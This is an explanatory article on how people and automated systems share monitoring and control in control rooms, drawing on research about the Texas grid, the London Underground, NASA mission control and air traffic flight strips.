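# How humans and automated systems share monitoring and control in joint operational work

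## What is joint operational work, and how is it studied?

In joint operational work, people and automated systems together keep a live process, such as air traffic or a power plant, within safe limits. The work takes place in control rooms, cockpits and operations centres, often day and night. Sociologists and anthropologists have studied it by watching and filming in these workplaces, while engineers and psychologists have built models of what the people and machines do together. Both lines of research took shape in the 1980s, when computers were taking over much of the controlling that people had done by hand.

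### A control room in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances the power grid for most of the state. A shift supervisor in its control room oversees six kinds of desk, according to ERCOT's supervisors' manual (2025). The operator at the Reliability Unit Commitment desk checks whether enough power stations will be running in the coming hours, and orders more to start if not. The Resource desk releases reserves. The Transmission and Security desk deals with the power lines and the companies that operate them, the DC-Tie desk with direct-current links to neighbouring grids, and another desk with reliability risk. An operator can train for any of the six desks and works rotating 12-hour shifts, according to ERCOT's job notice *System Operator 2*.

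An operator at the remaining desk, Real-Time, watches the frequency. The grid's current alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz) when generation matches use, and Electricity Forum's *Managing power grid for Texas a delicate balancing act* notes that every flick of a light switch changes the frequency. Too little generation lowers it and too much raises it. The target in the Real-Time manual, also from ERCOT (2025), is a frequency within 0.03 hertz of schedule.

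Machines do most of the balancing. A dispatch program calculates how much each power station should produce, and a fast-adjusting reserve corrects the small imbalances that arise between runs. If the frequency drops sharply, more reserves respond automatically: batteries and similar resources at 59.85 hertz, certain hydroelectric plants at 59.80, and at 59.70 relays that disconnect large customers who are paid to allow it.

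The operator checks that the program's solution "has solved and is reasonable". If the frequency falls below 59.95 hertz, the operator can rerun the program, telephone the companies whose stations lag behind their targets, or enter an offset, a manual correction to the amount of generation the program aims for. If the frequency stays below 59.91 hertz for 25 minutes, the Real-Time and Transmission and Security desks start cutting off ordinary customers, without needing approval from above. Operators may not change the tuning of the automatic controls unless support engineers direct it.

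An operator is a person who monitors and steers the process, whatever their job title. Monitoring means watching a process, a machine or a colleague to notice when something needs action. Control means acting on the process or holding the authority to do so. For most of a shift at the Real-Time desk, the operator has control in the second sense, because programs act on the process while the operator holds the authority.

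### Direct and supervisory control

In direct control, a person reads an instrument, compares the reading with the goal, moves a lever, and reads the instrument again. Someone steering a small boat does this continuously. In supervisory control, a computer runs this loop and a person oversees the computer.

The standard definition of supervisory control comes from a workshop that the US National Research Council held in 1983. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) sets out a strict sense, in which one or more operators set a computer's initial conditions, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer acts on the process through its own sensors and effectors. A broader sense also covers a computer that only condenses data into a display, or turns a command into detailed actions without checking the result. The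 operator may be unable to tell which kind of computer is in use, since all the information arrives through the same screen.

The name comes from an analogy with supervising staff. A manager gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better next time. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate at very short intervals, while learning feeds back into planning only over long ones. Their simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing.

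A person can switch between the two kinds of control at the same desk. When ERCOT transfers its systems from one site to another and the dispatch program stops producing valid solutions, the Real-Time operator manually enters increases and decreases in generation to hold the frequency. This is close to direct control, and it lasts until the program produces valid solutions again.

The five functions describe how one supervisor works with a computer. They leave out much of what happens in Texas, where a Real-Time operator who faces a shortage of generation turns to the shift supervisor and the Resource desk, both busy with other things. Researchers have to observe people at work to find out how they manage this.

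### Ethnomethodology and the trouble with plans

Ethnography is the study of people at work through long observation and conversation in their workplace. Many of the ethnographers who studied control rooms drew on ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that studies the methods people use to make their actions understandable to one another. Because of the name, newcomers mistake these for the researcher's methods.

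Harold Garfinkel, the American sociologist who founded ethnomethodology, was reacting against a sociology that treated social rules as facts to which people simply respond. He asked how people themselves create a recognisable order on each occasion by acting in ways that others can see and describe. Ethnomethodologists call such actions "accountable", meaning observable and reportable. Dirk vom Lehn (2017), in *Ethnomethodology*, uses basketball as an example. The players, rather than the rulebook, make a ball game basketball by playing in ways the others recognise, and the rules become relevant when someone invokes them, for instance to call a foul.

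Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised "expert" help system. She reported the study in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a thesis that became an influential book two years later. The system's designers had assumed that people act by carrying out plans and communicate by recognising each other's plans. Suchman thought this confused plans with actions. A plan made in advance has to be vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances in full, so people must work out as they act how the plan applies to the present situation. Afterwards they describe what they did as if they had followed the plan, and leave out the improvising. In her view, a plan is a resource for action but does not determine it.

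Suchman compares a plan with a map. A map can omit most of the terrain because the traveller can see it, but the map does not show how to match it to the terrain. Suchman also takes from earlier anthropologists a comparison between a European navigator, who charts a course and works to stay on it, and a navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk, who steers towards an objective by wind, waves and stars and cannot describe the course beforehand. Suchman accepts that Europeans plan, but claims that everyone, with or without a plan, ultimately acts as the Trukese navigator does.

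The Texas manuals support this argument more than one might expect for such tightly regulated work. Their steps are numbered, but ERCOT explains that the numbers are only for indexing, and that the operator decides the order and omits or adds steps as conditions require. Even when operators must check that a solution is "reasonable", they have to judge what is reasonable in the circumstances. But the argument has limits. A threshold of 59.91 hertz for 25 minutes leaves little to interpret, and trained operators have rehearsed their procedures, unlike someone using a photocopier for the first time.

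Suchman retells an experiment in which Garfinkel had students ask a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students found coherent advice in the answers. When two answers contradicted each other, the students decided that the counsellor had learned more and changed his mind, or they reinterpreted the earlier answer. Similarly, a person and a machine can seem to understand each other when only the person is making sense of the exchange.

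### Reading a recording second by second

Suchman's study helped start what sociologists call workplace studies, which use ethnography and video to examine how people coordinate through talk, gesture and tools. Most of these studies are ethnomethodological. Heath, Knoblauch and Luff (2000), in *Technology and social interaction*, describe the usual method as extensive fieldwork, which some researchers supplement with detailed analysis of video. Much of this research took place in what Suchman named centres of coordination, such as airport operations rooms and the control rooms of the London Underground. These places combine a strict division of labour with a need to coordinate many simultaneous tasks.

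Researchers do the fieldwork first because someone unfamiliar with the work cannot tell from a recording what a display means or why a remark is urgent. They then pick out short fragments and play them repeatedly. Most transcribe the talk in the notation of conversation analysis, a close relative of ethnomethodology. This notation records silences in tenths of a second, the exact syllable at which one voice overlaps another, drawn-out sounds and false starts, all of which an ordinary transcript omits. The researchers then match the talk with glances, gestures and hands moving to a telephone or keyboard. Suchman's photocopier transcripts used parallel columns to separate what the users said and did from the small part of it, mainly button presses, that the machine could detect.

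Timing matters because it shows what people respond to. Suppose an operator reads a number aloud and a colleague at the next desk reaches for the telephone. If the colleague was already reaching before the operator read the number, the number cannot have prompted the movement. But if the colleague starts reaching half a second afterwards, and the operator then stops talking and turns back to the screen, both have treated the number as meant for the colleague. The analyst relies on what each person did next, which the two could see at the time as well as the analyst can on the tape.

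The best-known result of this method concerns ordinary conversation. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson found that at each point where a speaker could be finishing, the speaker may select who talks next, for instance by asking someone a question. If the speaker doesn't, whoever starts first takes the turn, and if no one starts, the current speaker may go on. Suchman cautions that these rules describe a practice that observers can see, and that speakers do not "know" them in the sense of being able to state them.

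### Joint cognitive systems and distributed cognition

The second tradition, cognitive systems engineering, started from the design of machines. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods launched it in 1983 with *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted 1999). The paper defines a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. An operator works with a mental model of the machine. The machine's design in turn assumes a certain kind of user, and the designer's task is to make that assumption fit real users.

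A joint cognitive system consists of people and machines treated as one unit, whose performance is judged as a whole. An analysis that Woods reported in *Cognitive Technologies* in 1985 shows why. It treats an automatic monitor and a human operator as two decision makers in series. The monitor raises an alert, and the operator weighs it against other data and decides what to do. Each has a sensitivity, which is the ability to tell a real fault from a false one, and a response criterion, which is the amount of evidence needed to trigger a response. A monitor with high sensitivity can still work poorly with its operator, because if its criterion strongly favours raising alerts, each alert provides very little information. An engineer who tested only the monitor would miss this problem. *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from IFATCA, the international federation of air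 traffic controllers' associations, applies the same idea to automation and AI, and counts the designer as part of the joint system too.

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot, treated the whole cockpit as the thing that thinks. An airliner slowing down to land must change the shape of its wings in stages, and each shape has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) follows these speeds through the cockpit of an MD-80 jet. About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the weight, say 122,000 pounds, from a display and turns a booklet to the card for that weight. The card lists the speeds, from 227 knots with the wing in its cruising shape down to 128 for landing. The pilots slide small markers, called speed bugs, to some of these values on the rim of each airspeed dial. The booklet and dials then serve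 as part of the cockpit's memory, so the pilots don't have to recall the speeds. They can see when to act as the needle approaches a marker.

Hutchins's theory is called distributed cognition. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) base it on two principles in *Distributed Cognition*. First, a cognitive process includes all the elements that work together to carry it out, even those outside a person's body. Second, handling objects or passing information between people can be as much a part of that process as reasoning in the head. Cognition can therefore be spread across a group, between people and their tools, and over time. For example, when one pilot sets a marker, it changes what both pilots have to do later.

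### What counts as evidence

The traditions share some methods. Hutchins observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit, and Hollan and colleagues' methods include interviews and video recordings. Cognitive systems engineers also ask people to think aloud, fill in rating scales or sort cards into categories. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* notes that they often study specific issues over limited periods, aiming for results that a designer can use directly.

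Engineers in this tradition and ethnomethodologists disagree about hidden mental states. The engineers infer them and include them in models, for example the operator's picture of the machine or the criterion for believing an alarm. Ethnomethodologists attribute to people only what those people make evident to one another. Suchman supports this restraint with an example from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Someone who dashes out of an office does not consciously believe that the floor continues beyond the door, but if asked later will say that of course they believed it. The question produced the belief, so a researcher who included it in a model of the dash might be adding something that was never there.

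Hutchins takes a position between the two camps. He first describes the cards, dials and spoken words that anyone in the cockpit can observe, then asks what the pilots must be doing internally, given those observations. Heath and colleagues call this a "curious mixture" because he places thinking outside the head but still describes it in the language of representations and computation.

The better approach depends on the research question. A close reading of recordings is strong evidence of how colleagues coordinate, because they can only act on each other's thoughts if those thoughts are expressed in some way. But a recording of an operator watching a steady screen for twenty minutes shows almost nothing about whether that person would catch a fault. A designer who needs to know this before the system exists has little choice but to build a model and test it.

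## How do people in a control room keep track of one another's work?

The classic recordings of control room staff at work come from the London Underground. Christian Heath and Paul Luff, sociologists at King's College London, began a project there with the operating company, which was bringing multimedia technology into its line control rooms (Heath and Luff, 1990, *Collaboration and control*). Using fieldwork and video, they found that two people with separate jobs could coordinate closely while saying little to each other. The pair relied on mutual monitoring, meaning that each kept track of the other's activity while doing their own work.

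### The Bakerloo Line control room

*Collaborative Activity and Technological Design* (Heath and Luff, 1991) describes the Bakerloo Line control room, where staff sit two to a desk. The Line Controller manages the train service. The divisional information assistant sits beside the Controller and uses a public address system to tell passengers at the stations what to expect. Both have monitors that show camera pictures of the platforms. They face the fixed line diagram, a strip of lights that shows where each train is.

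Everyone in the room uses a paper timetable to judge how good the service is. Small delays and incidents keep putting trains off schedule, so the Controller spends much of the shift managing the gaps between them, for instance by having two trains swap places. During serious disruption, the Controller marks temporary changes on the timetable. Colleagues need to know about these changes because people working from different versions of the timetable could make the disruption worse.

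*Team work* (Heath and Luff, 2000) describes a strict division of labour in railway control rooms, with detailed formal procedures. Formally, the Controller runs trains and the assistant talks to passengers, but the Bakerloo staff divided the work more flexibly in practice and helped each other through difficulties.

### From a radio call to a public announcement

Most changes to the trains affect passengers somewhere, so the assistant has to know what the Controller is doing. But the Controller has the least time to explain when many changes need to be announced. *Control Rooms*, Martin's overview of this research, describes how the assistant keeps up by listening in on the Controller's calls to drivers.

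Typically, a train is running late, and the Controller and the assistant can both see the gap on the line diagram. The Controller calls a driver with an instruction. The assistant overhears the call while doing another task, and works out from the train and the instruction what will happen at the platforms. The assistant can check the diagram and prepare an announcement while the Controller is still talking, then make it almost as soon as the Controller has settled matters with the driver. Nobody has to ask for the announcement, and the Controller doesn't have to stop to check whether anyone was listening.

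The call gives the driver an instruction. Passengers need to know when to expect the next train, so the assistant has to work that out from the instruction before making the announcement.

When the Controller has just decided to change the order of the trains and the assistant announces the consequences, the assistant must have picked up the decision from the Controller, because the lights on the diagram show only where the trains are. Heath and Luff add that the shared displays are also not enough to make sense of a colleague's cues. The assistant has followed the day's crises and timetable changes, which they call its "natural history", and uses that knowledge to understand each new call.

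Martin reports that Controllers help colleagues listen in by wording their calls so that others can follow them, stressing certain actions, and looking pointedly at the line diagram. Heath and Luff apply the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the person a speaker is addressing and the other people who can see or hear. The call is mainly for the driver, but the Controller also shapes it for the assistant.

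Changes to the timetable are harder to follow, because the Controller works them out alone, on paper, before calling anyone. Heath and Luff noticed Controllers muttering numbers as they did this. The muttering isn't addressed to anyone and needs no answer, but it lets the assistant follow the revision as it develops and prepare for it. Controllers may mutter for their colleagues' benefit or because arithmetic is easier out loud, but the coordination depends only on whether the assistant hears the numbers and acts on them.

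The assistant also watches for things the Controller has missed. In one episode, the Controller is on the telephone and is not reacting to a crisis on the line. The assistant looks rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor, trying to attract the Controller's attention. A Controller who notices can follow the glances to the problem and deal with it. A spoken correction would interrupt the call and intrude on the Controller's job of running the trains.

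### How much to demand of a colleague

People use some of these techniques to gather information. Overhearing takes no extra effort from the speaker and leaves the listener's eyes and hands free. A glance at a colleague shows what that person is attending to, if the displays are far enough apart to tell which one they are looking at. Heath and Luff therefore warned against giving everyone an individual display, because colleagues can learn little from someone who looks at the same small screen all day.

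Other techniques share information, such as talking aloud so that colleagues can follow mental work they could not otherwise observe. A raised voice or a long stare at the diagram does the same more forcefully. Some of these actions demand more of the other person than others. A colleague can ignore a muttered number without being rude, but has to answer a direct question, even if only to say "not now". Staff can therefore choose an action that suits the urgency of the problem and how busy the other person appears to be.

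An assistant who makes an announcement just after the Controller finishes talking to a driver gives passengers current information and avoids announcing a plan that the driver might still disrupt. People in the room can also hear the announcement, so it can show the Controller that the assistant has understood.

### Awareness as something people do

Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work, a field that studies and designs technology for groups, came to discuss all this as "awareness". Martin recalls that it seemed especially important for people working at a distance, who can't pick up what colleagues are doing by sitting near them. Designers wanted their systems to supply the missing information, such as who had changed a document and what colleagues were working on.

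In *Configuring Awareness*, Heath, Svensson and colleagues (2002) thought the concept of awareness remained relatively unexplored. They used recordings from several workplaces to examine how people "produce and sustain" awareness through their dealings with one another. People make selected parts of their work visible and encourage colleagues to notice things they might otherwise miss. They usually do this unobtrusively, so that the colleague can discover the event without stopping for an explanation.

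The assistant's glances show that awareness is something people actively produce, rather than a passive state. The line diagram was in front of both people the whole time, but the Controller was not attending to it. The assistant had to act to make the Controller aware, and did so in a way that suited someone on the telephone. Staff also have to select what they make noticeable. If they made everything they did equally noticeable, they would swamp each other, and a computer system that broadcast every action would have the same effect. Psychologists who define awareness as knowledge in an operator's head would still apply the term to the result of the glance, rather than the glance itself.

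Camera surveillance raises a further difficulty, because the passengers on screen, unlike colleagues in the room, do nothing to help the supervisor follow what they are doing. Luff and Heath (1999), in *Surveying the Scene*, studied the rooms from which Underground staff watch stations by closed-circuit television. They found that staff actively survey the stations rather than taking in whatever the screens show. Staff can also speak to passengers over loudspeakers and watch how they respond. With no colleague on the platform to point out problems, supervisors must decide for themselves where to look, and they presumably get better at this with experience of the station.

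### Four conversations at once

NASA's mission control in Houston had to coordinate many more people, in several rooms. During space shuttle flights, about sixteen flight controllers worked in a front room with the flight director. Each controller was responsible for one part of the shuttle, such as its electrical systems, and had specialist support staff in a back room. They talked over voice loops, audio channels heard by everyone who has selected them. *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, 1999) reports on more than 130 hours of observation during parts of four missions and 27 simulations.

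A flight controller selects loops on a touch screen and listens through a headset. Controllers can listen to many loops but speak on only one at a time, and they turn up the ones that matter most at the moment. They typically monitor at least four:

- On the Flight Director loop, front-room controllers report important matters to the flight director, briefly.
- On the Air-to-Ground loop, one controller, known as CAPCOM, talks to the astronauts.
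- A Front-to-Back loop carries detailed discussion between a front-room controller and the support staff.
- A conference loop stays silent until controllers with connected systems have a problem to discuss.

CAPCOM sits next to the flight director, but the two mostly talk over the loop so that everyone else can hear. Similarly, the Underground Controller words a call so that it also informs the assistant.

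A flight controller can't follow four conversations closely at once, but knows roughly what to expect on each voice loop and turns to one when something on it doesn't fit. Patterson and colleagues quote an earlier study of aircraft carriers, which also use voice loops, where experienced staff "do not 'listen' so much as monitor for deviations".

Researchers recorded how controllers kept track of one another's work during the launch of the space shuttle mission STS-76. A back-room specialist noticed that the shuttle's hydraulic fluid was decreasing and told the front-room controller for mechanical systems over their Front-to-Back loop. The two diagnosed a leak, estimated its rate separately, then compared results and settled on 0.3 to 0.6 per cent a minute. The front-room controller reported the leak on the Flight Director loop. Everyone in mission control heard the report and knew that only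 a leak of 1 per cent a minute or more would force the shuttle to abandon its ascent. The flight director could already anticipate the mechanical controller's next recommendation, which was to close a valve to isolate the leak.

Meanwhile, many colleagues were waiting for news from the booster engine controller, because faulty booster sensors had cut short the previous mission. The controller heard the discussion of the leak, judged it more important, and waited for a pause before reporting that the engines had performed normally. The excerpt lasts two minutes.

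When they heard about the leak, many flight controllers immediately switched on the mechanical team's Front-to-Back loop, where they could hear the reasoning behind the brief report. The mechanical controller at first recommended cutting the mission from seven days to three. Every controller soon had to estimate how that would affect his or her own systems, and those who had listened in had more time to do it.

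Listening in also helps controllers decide when to interrupt. Before calling a colleague on another team, a controller would listen to that colleague's Front-to-Back loop to find out how busy the team was. A colleague who is still too busy to talk can reply "Standby" and carry on working. Unlike a telephone caller on hold, the waiting controller doesn't tie up the only line. In a crisis, a controller can say "Break! Break!" on the Flight Director loop to get everyone's attention at once.

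Much of what controllers share over the voice loops is interpretation rather than raw data. Patterson and colleagues imagine a system in which each controller could view everyone else's data screens. A controller from another team would see the fluid readings fall but have to work out whether the cause was a leak or a change in temperature. On the loop, that controller hears the conclusion of the people who know the system best, although a mistaken conclusion spreads just as easily.

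The study did not compare mission control with one that lacked voice loops, so it can't show how much time the loops saved or how many errors they prevented. The controllers' own choices somewhat support its case. Those not assigned to STS-76 preferred to follow the launch by listening to the loops in an empty room rather than watching from the observation deck, and said they learned more that way.

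Voice loops also show that people become aware of one another's work not only through colleagues deliberately keeping them informed. Speakers on the Flight Director loop know they have an audience, but those on a Front-to-Back loop may not know who is listening, because listeners can join and leave unannounced. Awareness there depends mostly on the listener, who chooses the loop and recognises what matters in a conversation meant for someone else.

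### Do other control rooms work this way?

Most of the early studies concerned transport or emergency services. Reeves, Greiffenhagen and Perry (2022), in *Back to the Control Room*, tested their ideas in a control room used to direct an artistic performance. The performance, *I'd Hide You* by the artists' group Blast Theory, is a game of hide and seek in which three runners stream live video from city streets. Online players choose a runner to follow, send messages and score points by taking a snapshot when a rival comes into view. Reeves and colleagues filmed performances in Manchester and Sheffield.

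Three members of the control room team each watched a different runner's video, usually wearing headphones. The director stood behind them and talked to the runners by radio. As on the Underground, people watched one another's screens and used what they saw to time their own actions. But the headphones limited what the watchers could overhear, and each concentrated on their own runner. According to Reeves and colleagues, a strict hierarchy helped the team manage this restricted view. The watchers reported problems to the director, who also asked them how their runners were doing and decided what to say over the radio.

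The director also had to manage dull performances, which are a matter of taste and so harder to identify than a gap between trains. The director therefore radioed praise for a "lovely shot" or a nice reflection, which encouraged that runner to continue. All three runners shared the radio channel, so the other two could also learn what the director wanted. The video reached the control room 12 seconds late, so no one there could have timed their actions to a runner's as closely as the Bakerloo assistant timed actions to the Controller's.

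Ambulance control rooms fall somewhere between these two. Martin's study in Manchester describes how a dispatcher with little to do would look over at a neighbour's workload and offer to help. When the service was stretched, dispatchers and supervisors pooled what they knew about road conditions and how stressed the drivers were. They monitored each other but also had to negotiate openly. Mutual monitoring seems common wherever people share a room and depend on each other's work. The almost wordless version on the Underground probably needs two people side by side whose tasks closely follow one another.

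Air traffic controllers sometimes have to notice that a colleague's goal has changed. They normally aim to move aircraft efficiently within safety limits. When two aircraft get too close, or are about to, safety becomes the main goal, and the controllers involved have to make the switch together. In *Co-constructing safety*, Gyles and Bearman (2025) examined how they do this. From 231 incident reports by a major air traffic service, they kept the 27 in which controllers had interacted with one another, and found 27 joint changes of goal. A controller stated the need for the change in only one case. Controllers discussed a new plan in 13 cases and only a new action in the other 13, so a colleague had to infer the change of goal from the plan or action.

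In the one explicit case, the departure controller was transferring two converging turboprop airliners to an en route controller when an automatic conflict alert appeared on the en route controller's display. Nine seconds later, the en route controller told the departure controller that the aircraft were closing and "you need to do something before they call". Within another four seconds, the departure controller was turning one of them away. They came no closer than 5.2 nautical miles, just above the required 5. Even here, the en route controller never mentioned safety or efficiency, so the case was explicit only in a loose sense.

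In another incident, an approach controller had forgotten that an Airbus A330 counts as a heavy aircraft, which leaves strong turbulence behind it, and was letting a smaller airliner close the gap to 4 nautical miles instead of 5. The controller realised the mistake and admitted it to a colleague in the tower. The tower controller asked whether the pilot of the smaller airliner could see the Airbus, because a pilot who can see the aircraft ahead may follow it more closely. The pilot couldn't, so the tower controller offered to arrange it. Neither controller announced a change of priorities, but the tower controller inferred from the admission what was needed and had the new arrangement in place 23 seconds later.

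Inference was slower in a third case. A tower controller asked an approach controller whether to break off a training aircraft's practice landing or leave it ahead of a Boeing 737. The approach controller realised from the question that the 737 was heading for the same runway, not a different one, and asked the tower to break off the practice landing. The tower controller then asked for a heading and gave it to the pilot, but judged that the aircraft needed to turn further and had to agree a second heading with approach. About forty seconds passed between the first question and the agreement on the second heading.

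Gyles and Bearman count an interaction as optimal if it takes one statement, one reply and one action. Nearly half of the 27 interactions did not meet this standard. Gyles and Bearman worry that a colleague who has to infer a change of goal may infer the wrong goal when seconds matter, and they propose a formal structure for communicating such changes.

The evidence for this worry is suggestive but incomplete. Gyles, who has more than 35 years' experience in air traffic control, inferred most of the goals from the controllers' plans and actions. A second researcher recoded six of the reports and agreed well with the first coding, but both were reading accounts of past incidents. The selection also favours incidents in which controllers talked to each other. If a controller had silently noticed and dealt with a colleague's problem, the transcript would have shown no interaction, and the report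 would probably have been excluded. The study therefore can't show how often silent inference succeeds, though it does show that controllers keep relying on inference in emergencies, when a colleague has little time to correct a misunderstanding.

### When overhearing fails

Overhearing in the Bakerloo room depends on the two people sitting close together. Railway companies still move staff to get this benefit. Exchange Extra's *There are new roles and new surroundings for some of our colleagues* reports that the controllers for London's Mildmay and Suffragette lines have moved to Upminster to work alongside their counterparts from the infrastructure company Network Rail. The move is part of a programme intended to make decisions during disruption faster and better, though that is not a measured result.

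Employers can also make some of this monitoring a formal duty. Transport for London requires its line information specialists to look out for potential service problems and point them out to the service controller. Someone with that duty has less reason to worry about interfering in the controller's work, but still has to choose a moment when the controller can listen.

Putting more people in the room creates noise, and a conversation that helps people at one desk may distract those at the next. LURS, the London Underground Railway Society, records that the control room at Cobourg Street, which ran the Victoria and Northern lines, acquired a large glass screen to reduce the noise, but the screen didn't work and staff later did without it. Voice loops let each listener adjust the volume, but Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that every broadcast gives people more to attend to, and advise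 reserving broadcasts for important announcements.

Mistakes can still spread between controllers in the same room. London Reconnections' *Thirty Centimetres of Safety* describes an incident in which a train driver called the control room about a problem near Peckham Rye station in London. The service controller recognised that the problem was too complicated for the regular checklist, so skipped it and passed the driver to an incident response controller elsewhere in the room. The service controller had wrongly assumed that the train was at least partly in the platform and presented this to the response controller as fact. The train information display seemed to confirm it. Running through the checklist would have exposed the error quickly. Relying on a colleague's interpretation saves time, but it may also remove the independent check that a second person could have provided.

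Overhearing also doesn't help someone who wasn't there. A handover transfers control from one person or machine to another, and an operator arriving for a shift has missed hours of remarks and decisions. Patterson and Woods, in *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, observed sixteen handovers during STS-76. What an incoming flight controller already knew affected the update, and when the outgoing controller left something out, the incoming one could be unprepared for what came next. They saw the same risk in plans to keep some flight controllers on call instead of on duty. A controller who comes in only when something goes wrong hasn't been listening to the voice loops, so a colleague has to stop and explain in the middle of an anomaly.

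## What do flight strips and other shared records do for coordination?

Written records let operators who have just come on shift catch up on what they weren't there to overhear. Air traffic controllers have kept such a record on paper since 1936, when John Huber, a controller at Newark, designed a board that held a paper strip for each flight. According to IFATCA's *The Controller* (2021), his board replaced one with metal slates so heavy that controllers moved them with a pedal and pulley.

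A flight strip is a paper or electronic slip that shows one aircraft's plan and the instructions given to it. Potthast's *Ethnography of a Paper Strip* (2008) attributes much of the research interest in air traffic control to the strip's unlikely survival into the computer age.

### One aircraft's strip

The control centre at Athis-Mons, near Paris, handles aircraft flying between airports over about a fifth of France. It divides this airspace into sectors. At each desk, a radar controller talks to the pilots, while a planning controller organises the incoming traffic and coordinates with other sectors. A few minutes before an aircraft arrives, a printer produces its strip.

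*Is Paper Safer?* by Mackay explains the strip for Air France flight 540, from Bordeaux to Orly airport in Paris. The strip gives altitudes as flight levels, in hundreds of feet, so 310 means 31,000 feet.

| Part of the strip | What the printer put there | What the controller added | What the addition means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | AFR 540, radar code 4332, Boeing 737, speed 450, Bordeaux to Orly | A circle round Orly's code | Orly's approach controllers will take over this aircraft |
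| Requested level | 310, and the name of the next sector | A slash | The controller has authorised the level and the pilot has agreed |
| Level in this sector | 310 | 250 and a downward arrow | The aircraft is descending to 25,000 feet |
| Route | Four beacons, with times from 13:13 to 13:31 | A "V" over the last beacon | The pilot may fly straight from the first beacon to the last |

A planning controller who has been on the telephone can see from these marks that the aircraft is descending and will not pass over the two middle beacons. Controllers underline each new level once the pilot agrees to it, which also makes the strip the legal record of the agreement. If a level is not underlined, the pilot has not yet agreed to it. The printed times are estimates, so controllers check the radar for the aircraft's actual position.

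A strip's position matters as much as the writing on it. A planning controller may keep a new strip out of the radar controller's sight until it becomes relevant, then move it to the edge of their view. If the problem is urgent, the planning controller lays the strip on top of the radar controller's board, though the radar controller can still finish something else before dealing with it. Once the strip is in the rack, a controller can slide it sideways, out of line with the others, as a reminder that something needs settling. Controllers also put the strips of two conflicting aircraft next to each other.

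Strips can reveal a conflict well before the aircraft are close. Potthast did fieldwork at the Karlsruhe centre in Germany, where strips arrive about 20 minutes ahead of the aircraft. If two strips show the same crossing point, time and altitude, the controller has that long to resolve the conflict, for instance by asking one pilot to change level. When the pilot confirms, the controller crosses out the old level and writes in the new one. When an aircraft is leaving the sector, the controller gives the pilot the next sector's radio frequency, hears the pilot confirm it, says "bye-bye" and throws the strip away, so the colleague at the same desk can see that the aircraft no longer needs their attention.

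When an aircraft moves from one sector to the next, the next sector has already printed its own strip. In an airport control tower, controllers instead hand or throw a single strip from desk to desk as the aircraft taxis and takes off.

### The order of the strips and the order of the sky

Around 1990, Hughes, Randall, Shapiro and colleagues from Lancaster University studied a British control room with 16 desks, each staffed by two controllers, two assistants and a sector chief. University of St Andrews' *Multiple Representations of Information* summarises how the staff combined radar and strips. They used the radar to check the current situation, such as whether two aircraft would pass 2,000 feet apart as planned. The strips helped them plan, because those for aircraft about to enter the sector had their own part of the rack. Staff could see there how much traffic was coming and arrange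 the flight paths in advance.

Any of the five people in the group could write on a flight strip, each in a different colour of pen. They crossed out old details but left them legible. *Artifact as an Audit Trail*, from the University of St Andrews, describes how this let controllers recover a flight's "trajectory", meaning what they had done with it and why it was where it was. They also "cocked out" a problem strip from its slot so that the whole group would notice it.

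The Lancaster team concluded that the orderliness of the strips "stands proxy for the orderliness of the skies". Controllers used the rack to work out how to arrange the traffic, then radioed instructions to pilots. The team also found that handling the strips by hand kept controllers attending to the traffic. A controller who has to find a place for a new strip must look at the ones already there, and may notice a conflict while doing so. Having a computer sort the strips could remove this opportunity to notice conflicts.

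Fieldwork can establish that controllers look at the traffic as they sort the strips, but not that they would look less if a computer did the sorting. Controllers also need more than strips to coordinate. In *The Coordinative Functions of Flight Strips*, Berndtsson and Normark (1999) found that controllers at the Copenhagen centre also depended on a shared database of flight plans and a large body of rules.

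### Four months with a Paris team

The French national research centre for air traffic control asked Mackay how to help controllers move from paper to computers. Mackay followed one team at Athis-Mons for four months, including nights and weekends, and spent the first six weeks only watching and talking. The study produced detailed notes on more than 100 hours of work, with almost 50 hours of video.

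The controllers routinely checked each aircraft on the radar and then on its strip, over and over, whether they had one aircraft or two dozen. Several were suspicious of tools that would spare them these checks in busy periods, because they feared they would stop paying attention in quiet ones. A controller taking over a desk usually touched every strip and rearranged a few. The newcomer rarely took more than a minute to start directing traffic, and a colleague stayed nearby for about five more minutes in case of trouble.

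Controllers differed in how much they wrote on the strips. Students wrote the most, partly to show that they knew the rules. A few senior controllers wrote very little and filled in their strips just before the next team arrived. Mackay found that everyone wrote least when the traffic was most complex, though they kept touching the strips. An earlier French study, which Mackay cites, found that controllers wrote more as traffic increased. Both findings could be right if writing increases with traffic up to a point and then falls. In that case, the strips are least complete in the most complex traffic, when a colleague stepping in to help most needs them.

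Mackay also visited seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands. At Maastricht, some sectors had replaced paper with a screen, but over two days only a student taking a qualification test used the electronic strips. Controllers said the automatic arrangement of the strips made them useless, and all of them kept a pad of paper for notes. At Amsterdam's approach centre, about 80 per cent of the roughly 50 used strips the host gave Mackay had writing on them, although the host had said that controllers never wrote on strips anymore.

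The Maastricht case is weaker evidence for paper strips than it seems. Aircraft there crossed a sector in two to five minutes, compared with an average of 25 or more in Paris, so controllers could mostly react to what they saw on the radar and might have ignored a better display too.

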